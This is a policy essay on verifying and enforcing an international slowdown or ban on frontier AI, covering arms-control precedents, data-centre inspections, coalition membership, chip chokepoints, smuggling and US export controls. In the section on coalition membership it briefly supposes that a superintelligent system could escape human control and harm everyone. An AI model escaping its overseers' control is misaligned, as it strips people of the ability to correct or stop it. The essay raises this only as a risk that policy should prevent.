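Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed no useful secrets, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. This partly answers the winner-takes-all problem, but it assumes that the state can still respond as quickly as before. A country that had dismantled its training clusters and sent its researchers home could not, so a safe pause would have to preserve each side's ability to restart.

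Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can turn out. After the Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that hid his weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed inspections even after he had suspended the programmes, and American officials took this as a sign that he had something to hide.

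Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and Britain feared that inspections would expose how poorly it had prepared for war. In the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but satellites later made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors, and the SALT I agreement followed. The 1987 missile treaty needed inspections. American negotiators first demanded access "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept such access at their own sites. They settled for narrower access and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

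A large data centre is somewhat like a warship because it is big and needs a lot of power. Its work is more like interwar aviation, because the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train a forbidden model. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note a further difficulty, that governments do not want to limit the valuable civilian uses of such technology. The building may also hold model weights, customers' data and military work. An inspector who learned its layout, software and power supply could help somebody steal a model or sabotage the site.

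By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, commercial data centres with few other secrets should be the easiest to open to inspectors, and those of armies and intelligence agencies the hardest. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran made a similar distinction. It provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. A similar compromise for AI would exclude some of the sites that a rival fears most, but it might still work if those sites had too few chips for a quick breakout. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes, so the 18.9 months may be too optimistic.

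### A ban without inspections

Governments sometimes agree to limits with no means of checking compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

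The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. They began to grasp the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

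In the compliance condition, both p and L were close to zero, so even a modest gain made cheating worthwhile. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them. It had little to gain from cheating and didn't need inspections to make it comply, but it had no way to prove its restraint. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

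Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss violators and put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is severe here because a small laboratory can make vaccines or weapons with much the same equipment. Frontier AI should be easier to monitor as long as it requires thousands of chips and megawatts of power.

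### David Sacks's objection

In September 2026 Trump's adviser David Sacks said that, unlike in the Cold War, it would be impossible to verify whether the other side honoured its commitments. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," the Associated Press quoted him as saying. He added that China had already rejected a slowdown and that the United States should not "hand the whole ball game to China".

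The claim that "we can't verify" is a technical one, and for now it is largely right. Even some people who want a deal agree. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, expects a disaster to drive Trump and Xi into emergency talks, but he told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist today. Still, calling verification impossible goes too far. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis that found it possible to detect a hidden facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is only one analysis, active concealment needs more study, and a site that size could already break a limit of 10^25 operations. The Cold War comparison also works against Sacks, because the superpowers could not verify a missile freeze in 1964 either, and better satellites changed that within a few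 years.

The lack of trust between rivals is a real political problem, but it is a weaker objection to a deal than it sounds, because Coe and Vaynman show that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. A more fundamental objection is that rivals may want different things. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the stability that the United States is trying to preserve. Rivals with conflicting aims can still reach a deal if it would make both better off, but if one side sees no benefit in restraint, monitoring cannot create one.

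The diplomatic record on whether China has rejected a slowdown is less clear than Sacks suggested. China's foreign ministry condemned Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering, but a former Chinese ambassador to Washington called for more dialogue on AI the next day. In the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University expected little beyond a statement of principles and said concrete steps might take "some accident or crisis".

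Sacks's remark about handing over the ball game assumes that the United States would hold back while China raced, which verification is supposed to prevent. It also reflects his view that the gain from winning is high and the danger is low. In June he told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", and that there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe (*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Better inspections alone would probably not persuade him to support a slowdown, but evidence of danger might, since he said he was open to it. In May he had thought it worth exploring an agreement with China on cyber standards, because neither country wants rogue actors to misuse AI models (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*).

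## Which countries would have to join

An AI agreement between the United States and China alone would leave gaps. Taiwan manufactures most of the chips that both countries want, and Chinese companies rent computers across South-East Asia. A coalition of states that accept common limits, and act together towards those that do not, therefore needs three kinds of member. Some build frontier models, so the limits apply directly to their companies. Others own or host large numbers of AI chips, which a developer could use to escape a limit at home. A few control irreplaceable steps in chip production and can stop countries outside the coalition from building up their own stock of chips.

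### Who has the compute

Very few countries build frontier models. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute used for notable models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on Epoch AI's database up to August 2026. The essay *America First* calls the United States the only country that can produce a frontier model. That may be true of the best models, but a coalition could hardly ignore Chinese developers who are only months behind.

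Chips are almost as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful. India has 1.6 percent of global compute, according to the Hindi news site ABP Live. Older figures in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* put the EU below 5 percent.

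Companies can use chips located in other countries. *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (iG, 2026) reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that by the end of 2026 about 24 percent of China's compute would come from remote access to foreign data centres, three quarters of them in South-East Asia. If Epoch AI's 10 percent covers only machines inside China, adding rented ones raises the share available to Chinese companies to about 13 percent. IFP concedes that remote use is hard to measure because cloud providers rarely reveal their customers.

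American companies control even more. Five of them own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Google alone has about a quarter, or around 5 million H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same total capacity). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates for the whole of China, 2.7 million based on supply and 2.8 million based on demand. The close match is only limited confirmation, because the demand estimate assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are busy at any moment, and each percentage point of error in that assumption changes the result by about 186,000.

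Google's holdings imply a world total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Ten thousand of them, or 0.05 percent of that total, can perform 10^25 operations in a month. India's 1.6 percent share would be about 320,000. A country can therefore have far too little compute to compete at the frontier but more than enough to break a compute limit.

### The narrow points in chip production

An AI chip starts as a design, which a specialised factory prints onto silicon wafers. The printing process, lithography, needs extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to draw the finest circuits efficiently. Another step, packaging, joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks advanced processors, memory and packaging, which chip designers compete for in an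 increasingly strained supply chain.

At most of these steps, production depends on a handful of companies. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, names most of the suppliers in this table:

| Step | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other US companies | Huawei designs its own AI chips |
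| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC makes them without EUV, at higher cost |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Prototype, no commercial machine known |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT is trying to catch up with older generations |

China's main weakness is production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. ABP Live reported a forecast that Chinese suppliers would supply half of their home market in 2026, but American export controls keep many of the better chips out of that market.

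Lithography will probably take China the longest to develop. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has been working towards mass production of HBM3, while its Korean competitors have moved on to HBM4.

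MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI chips. This is a strong argument, but it depends on China joining, because outside the coalition China would be the country most likely to replicate the whole chip supply chain. Export controls also give it a powerful reason to try.

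The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would be important members even if they never trained a frontier model. Japan and Germany also have some leverage, since Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment and ASML relies on German mirrors and lasers. Taiwan's membership would be difficult because Beijing regards it as part of China and would hardly accept it as a separate party to a treaty. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for working around this. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades through an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan is not a member.

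### Different rules need different members

A common testing standard can work among a few allies. If the United States, Britain and Japan required the same tests before a model's release, their citizens would be safer and their companies would avoid duplicate procedures, even if China tested nothing. Other countries could join later.

The longer a slowdown is meant to last, the more countries have to join. If members stop frontier AI development completely, a nine-month delay requires every country less than nine months behind to join, and a two-year delay requires every country less than two years behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere,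 the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A ban on superintelligence has no end date, so any lead its members hold will eventually run out. A single capable state outside the agreement could build the system the members had given up. If that system escaped human control, members would suffer along with everyone else. MIRI adds that partial membership could make things worse, because the most careful developers would stop while the most reckless continued.

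The coalition has to include every country capable of building superintelligence and keep countries outside it from becoming capable. Not every country has to sign the ban, because one without enough chips can't build superintelligence. The coalition's task gets harder as training methods improve. If compute needs halved every year, a task that now takes ten thousand chips would take about 300 after five years, and the coalition would have to cover many more countries.

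### A core of the United States and China

Scher and colleagues drafted MIRI's agreement in November 2025 to try to meet the demands of a ban. The United States and China would lead it, and any other country could join. These two would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later add states with particular power over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the rules and their verification. In an emergency, it could change the compute thresholds immediately, and the change would stay in force for 30 days unless the Council objected.

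The limits are much stricter than those in the Sanders-Casar bill. Training above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. At the H100 speeds used earlier, a thousand chips would reach the upper threshold in about a month, and ten chips would reach the lower one in the same time. The upper threshold is low even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and anyone can download either. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

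The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Members would register their chips and gather them in monitored clusters, and they could take increasingly forceful action against anyone who came close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but they consider these drawbacks less serious than the danger of human extinction.

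This design excludes no country in principle, but it gives most countries no vote at first. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council reflects where power lies and can react quickly. The Dutch and South Korean governments might disagree, because they would have to restrict ASML, SK Hynix and Samsung under rules written by others. Their position in the supply chain gives them good reason to demand a seat on it.

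Countries that stayed outside the coalition would be a burden on it even if they had no plans to build superintelligence. MIRI points out that someone would have to pay to monitor them, that members could hide forbidden projects on their soil, and that a few emigrating researchers could greatly help an outside country's programme. The costs would be highest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. Small countries might therefore prefer to join late, so MIRI wants the richest members to pay for most of the early monitoring.

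The design's greatest weakness is that it would fail if either of its two leaders did not take part. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals can unite when they face a common threat. Its examples include the wartime alliance of Britain and the United States with the Soviet Union, and the truce between China's Nationalists and Communists during the Japanese invasion. In those cases, however, the threat was an invading army that nobody could overlook. MIRI acknowledges the objection that the threat from AI is neither clear nor external, but expects it to become clearer over time. The Chinese truce is also not very encouraging, because Nationalist and Communist troops were fighting each other again by 1941, when Japan still occupied much of the country.

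### Democracies first

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes starting with a coalition of democracies that already trust one another. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety rules, defend each other against hostile uses of AI, and refuse to use it for mass repression, while keeping authority over their own affairs. Membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew, so less like-minded countries might accept its standards and, ideally, the whole world would join.

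Amodei's September essay put less weight on winning and more on slowing down. In the first of its three steps, companies admit outside evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. They may need government help to do this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He adds that the steps need not follow strictly in this order.

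The final step covers agreements of very different strength. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises it as a sequence in which governments could start by prohibiting certain dangerous uses, then test models for acute risks, create a global standards body, and perhaps limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on AI progress would be much harder, because each side would have an enormous incentive to defect. Any agreement would need either strong verification or a scope so narrow that a violation could not give the violator a decisive military advantage.

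This is a good plan for testing standards and a reasonable one for a short slowdown. The coalition's members would have most of the world's compute and nearly all of the supply chain's chokepoints, and they could begin without waiting for China. But as long as China stays out, the coalition can slow down only until its lead runs out. Fist and colleagues want to extend that lead to gain more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) is more urgent, arguing that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead.

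In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei's June essay published by the Toda Peace Institute, a research centre in Tokyo, Ryan (2026) argues that a closed group will struggle with both verification and legitimacy. Its members cannot easily see what happens outside the group, where some of the danger lies, and outsiders have little reason to obey rules they did not help to write. Ryan notes that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons but neglects the main institutional lesson of the nuclear age, which is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections included rivals as well as friends. Amodei discusses developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although their weak health systems and computer networks may leave them especially exposed.

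Ryan would start a process on verification in the UN General Assembly, give exposed countries a central role in setting test standards, and let a body with broader membership certify the most dangerous systems. This would improve legitimacy, but it might take years, and the General Assembly cannot order a major power to stop. His criticism is also much weaker against a testing standard than against a ban, because most of the computers and companies to be tested are already inside a democratic coalition.

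Harsh descriptions of China may also make a deal with it harder to reach. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to the Straits Times, freelance policy adviser Falcucci doubted that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it a grave danger. Falcucci cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. The study did not cover political leaders, but democratic leaders who want a deal with China would have to persuade the same public.

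### Alliances on the nuclear model

The nuclear age also produced a different bargain, in which countries received technology in return for restraint. President Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, announced in 1953, offered help with civilian nuclear power and led to the creation of the IAEA. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adapts the idea to AI, proposing that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that do the same, and keep chips from those that might undercut the rules.

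Such a partnership would control much the same chips and companies as Amodei's coalition, but would tie the benefits more closely to safety rules. It could therefore admit an undemocratic country that accepted the rules and inspections. It would still leave out China at first, and any country that valued its freedom to develop AI more than the benefits.

Nuclear exports show how the bargain can fail. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Chips are just as easy to misuse, since a cluster exported for medical research can also train a forbidden model, so the supplier would have to be able to monitor the chips after delivery.

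Partners also need to know that the benefits will continue. On 12 June 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A government that had accepted strict rules in exchange for such access could reasonably have felt cheated. A lasting partnership would need a guarantee of access that no single US agency could revoke overnight.

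### Middle powers on their own

Other countries might also start without the United States and China. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that such countries could begin among themselves and then use to put economic and political pressure on outsiders, including the two superpowers. The proposal suits governments that fear superintelligence and see no sign that Washington or Beijing will stop developing it.

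Three middle powers, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, could together halt most production of advanced AI chips, but they could do little about the chips that already exist. If the United States has 72 percent of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, it could do more than a thousand training runs of 10^25 operations at once without importing another chip. A boycott would hurt as those chips aged and competitors needed more, but that might take years.

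The main chip producers are also badly placed to confront the United States. Taiwan and South Korea rely on it for defence, and ASML's machines contain American components, which gives Washington some control over their export. A middle-power coalition could agree on testing rules for its own markets and might help persuade the superpowers to negotiate. It could not enforce a ban on superintelligence against them, because the two countries most capable of building it would be outside the coalition.

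### Countries that host the chips

Some countries matter mainly because they offer land, electricity and permits for other people's chips. NDTV reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, an arrangement that American export rules allowed. If each chip ran as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10^25 operations in about eight days. Alibaba Cloud runs six data centres in Malaysia and opened the latest on 19 November 2026, according to iG.

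On the same day, the United States tightened its rules for chip exports to South-East Asia. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia now need American permission, and Washington has announced broader restrictions on data centres that give Chinese companies remote access to restricted chips. *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (The Rakyat Post, 2026) reports that data centres in these four countries and Brazil also fall under interim American rules. Malaysia has promised to cooperate but may find that difficult. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, The Straits Times). After a server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips, first delivered to a Malaysian customer, turned up in Shanghai, Malaysia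 also admitted that it has no specific law against re-exporting the chips.

The Gulf states could become even larger hosts. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. At 15 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, the campus could power about 3.3 million of them, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China. It may never reach its full size, but a coalition that ignored the Emirates would take a serious risk.

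A coalition needs less from these countries than from the United States or China. Malaysia has no frontier developer to restrain, and it would not have to share Amodei's views on democracy. It would have to record who owns and rents the chips, admit inspectors and stop unauthorised re-exports. Because Malaysia depends on imported chips, the supplying countries have strong leverage when they ask for this. But host countries also want Chinese customers and investment, so they would find it easier to comply with rules that China had accepted too.

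### What Chinese officials have said

China has been more receptive to managing AI risks jointly than to slowing AI development. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against reckless competition between countries and compared AI safety to the brakes a driver needs before accelerating. In April 2025, Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems.

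These statements show that Chinese leaders take at least some of the risks seriously, but none of them commits China to a limit on frontier development. The foreign ministry's hostile reaction to Amodei's September proposal suggests that persuading Beijing to accept one would be hard. A freeze at today's levels would leave China with about a tenth of the world's AI compute and the United States with seven times as much, so Beijing may fear that an agreement would make the American lead permanent. Scher and colleagues have the opposite fear, that an agreement would surrender that lead. Negotiators would need to address both concerns, perhaps with equal ceilings on each side's compute.

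China also objects to exclusive groups. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 stressed every country's equal right to develop AI and opposed drawing ideological lines. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. The proposal clearly serves China's interests, since an inclusive organisation based there would increase Beijing's influence. Even so, China's position leaves it room to join an agreement it helps to write, but very little room to join one that democracies have already drawn up.

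### Pax Silica

Some of the countries that control the chip supply chain already cooperate, though for a different purpose. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other AI inputs and to reduce dependence on China. The first signatories besides the United States included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the founding meeting but did not sign the declaration. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) considers such initiatives vital for coordination between allies on chip supplies.

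Pax Silica could be useful for a safety agreement among allies. It brings together chip producers and Gulf states that host data centers, and their officials could agree on common export records or on rules for cloud companies. But it has no mandate to limit AI development, and its members joined to build more AI. It would be harder to use for an agreement with China, because Beijing would be unlikely to trust inspectors or export rules from a group formed to reduce China's role.

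The Cold War offers two precedents. In 1949 the United States and its allies formed CoCom, a committee that restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc. The Soviet Union never joined, and the members dissolved the committee in 1994. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, included the Soviet Union from its first meetings in 1975, because both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China could set up a similar group for AI chips while Pax Silica continued to serve its members' commercial interests.

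Such a group would need a way to act when its members disagree. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, included Russia and made decisions by consensus. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used the consensus rule to block updates to the list of controlled technologies, and several Western countries began to coordinate new controls outside the Arrangement.

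## Keeping chips from outsiders and giving them reasons to join

Chip suppliers that act together can influence a country outside their coalition by refusing to sell it what a forbidden project would need, or by offering benefits only to members. The United States has tried withholding chips from China since 2022, so there is considerable evidence on how well that works. The best evidence on benefits and penalties comes from environmental treaties.

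### What suppliers can withhold

A ban on selling finished AI chips works quickly, because the outsider stops adding to its stock when deliveries end. But the outsider may have stockpiled chips beforehand, and it can smuggle in more. Withholding chipmaking machines gives suppliers longer-lasting leverage. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Anthropic, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, that a full set of these machines can produce chips for years and is exceptionally hard to replicate at home.

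Chipmaking machines also need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers. When US rules barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories in October 2022, the equipment makers Lam Research and KLA pulled staff out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC. YMTC kept producing, so withdrawing support works slowly at best. Chhabra wants American allies to match US restrictions, because otherwise a factory that loses its American suppliers can turn to Dutch or Japanese ones.

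An outsider can also rent chips that it can't buy. To prevent this, suppliers have to set conditions on chip sales to data centres in other countries and check whether the owners comply.

None of these measures removes the chips an outsider already has. How long those chips stay useful depends on the coalition's goal. In a race, an outsider that got no more chips would soon fall far behind. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grew at that rate, a country that held 10 percent of it and got no more chips would have 4 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two.

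A ban on superintelligence is different, because members also stop developing it. The main question is then how much the old chips can do, and for how long. ChinaTalk estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. That would be enough for 270 training runs of 10^25 operations every month. The chips also last for years. Meta reported roughly 200 faults in processors and their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, well over half the chips would still work after five years, even if every fault destroyed one.

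### The American controls against China

The American controls have held back China's own chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s, or almost 4 percent of Nvidia's output. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate by IFP, which puts Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of American output.

Memory is the main bottleneck in Chinese chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would produce only 11 percent as much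 compute as Nvidia.

Smuggled chips have made more of a difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI added up known allegations of diverted chips, discounted the doubtful ones and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It also estimated the number of dealers inside China and their sales, which gave about 700,000. The two figures are reassuringly close, although some of the same cases appear in both.

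Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports there.

Nearly 90 percent of the alleged diversion on Epoch AI's list comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent many of them on to China. A co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

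In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) says prosecutors allege that, starting in 2023, Lui used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. An arrest three years later may deter other smugglers, but it doesn't bring back the chips. Partners have begun to prosecute as well. Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

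### Licensed sales and rented chips

In December 2025 Trump decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not one of the newest. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials feared that a complete ban was speeding up China's efforts to replace American chips, and hoped that limited sales would slow those efforts.

The United States allowed H200 sales to China under fairly strict conditions. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), these sales could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold for use in the United States. Each chip had to be tested in the United States and incurred a 25 percent tariff. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the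 companies held back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use Chinese chips and reportedly worried that the American ones had hidden vulnerabilities.

In November, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so these chips would have increased ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese compute by more than a fifth. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

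The day before, the Commerce Department had released a rule on rented computers. Its export control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Sellers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this amount at about 750 H100s. At the speed used earlier, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations.

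The rule also covers chips already installed in foreign data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that owners who already rent out more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Sellers must record how a data centre checks its customers and must treat missing information as a warning sign. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, are exempt. The Commerce Department can respond to countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports.

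This is close to what a coalition would need to stop outsiders from renting compute, but a court may strike it down. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and that it had lobbied for a law to extend its authority. The department now says its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks. Chinese companies evidently expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

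### Whether the controls are worth having

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Smuggling is profitable and hard to stop. Developers also get more out of each chip than they used to, as DeepSeek showed when it built a strong model cheaply despite the restrictions. The paper adds that countries gain from spreading AI through their economies, which doesn't always require the best chips. American policy also changes so often that allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan struggle to plan around it.

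Chhabra calls access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, although it has given up revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies. McGuire agrees in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the controls should remain.

The evidence favours Chhabra on whether the controls slow China down. Even with smuggled chips, China has only about a tenth of the world's compute. American companies can use better algorithms too, so these do not cancel an advantage in chips. DeepSeek is a less convincing example than Chatham House suggests. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

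The doubts matter more if the aim is a ban. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3 percent of the world's total, but in a month they could perform 66 training runs of 10^25 operations each.

Chatham House would rather combine several controls, including compute thresholds, restrictions on who can send a model large numbers of queries, and identity checks for cloud customers. These are sensible additions to chip controls but a poor substitute for them, because an outsider with enough chips of its own doesn't need foreign clouds or models. But Chatham House is right that they would work only if allies adopted them together, since evaders look for gaps between national rules.

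Refusing to export to a country also gives it a reason to find other suppliers. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own production (Liu 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). Advanced lithography machines are much harder to replace than chemicals, but a coalition that relies only on refusing exports will probably lose leverage over time. It needs to give outsiders a reason to join before that happens.

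### Why coalitions stay small

A country may stay outside a coalition even if it wants the coalition to succeed, because it benefits from the members' restraint anyway. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett published a model of this problem for environmental treaties. Suppose that each of ten identical states gives up 3.5 if it holds back, and that its restraint provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. No state would hold back alone, since it would give up 3.5 to gain 1.

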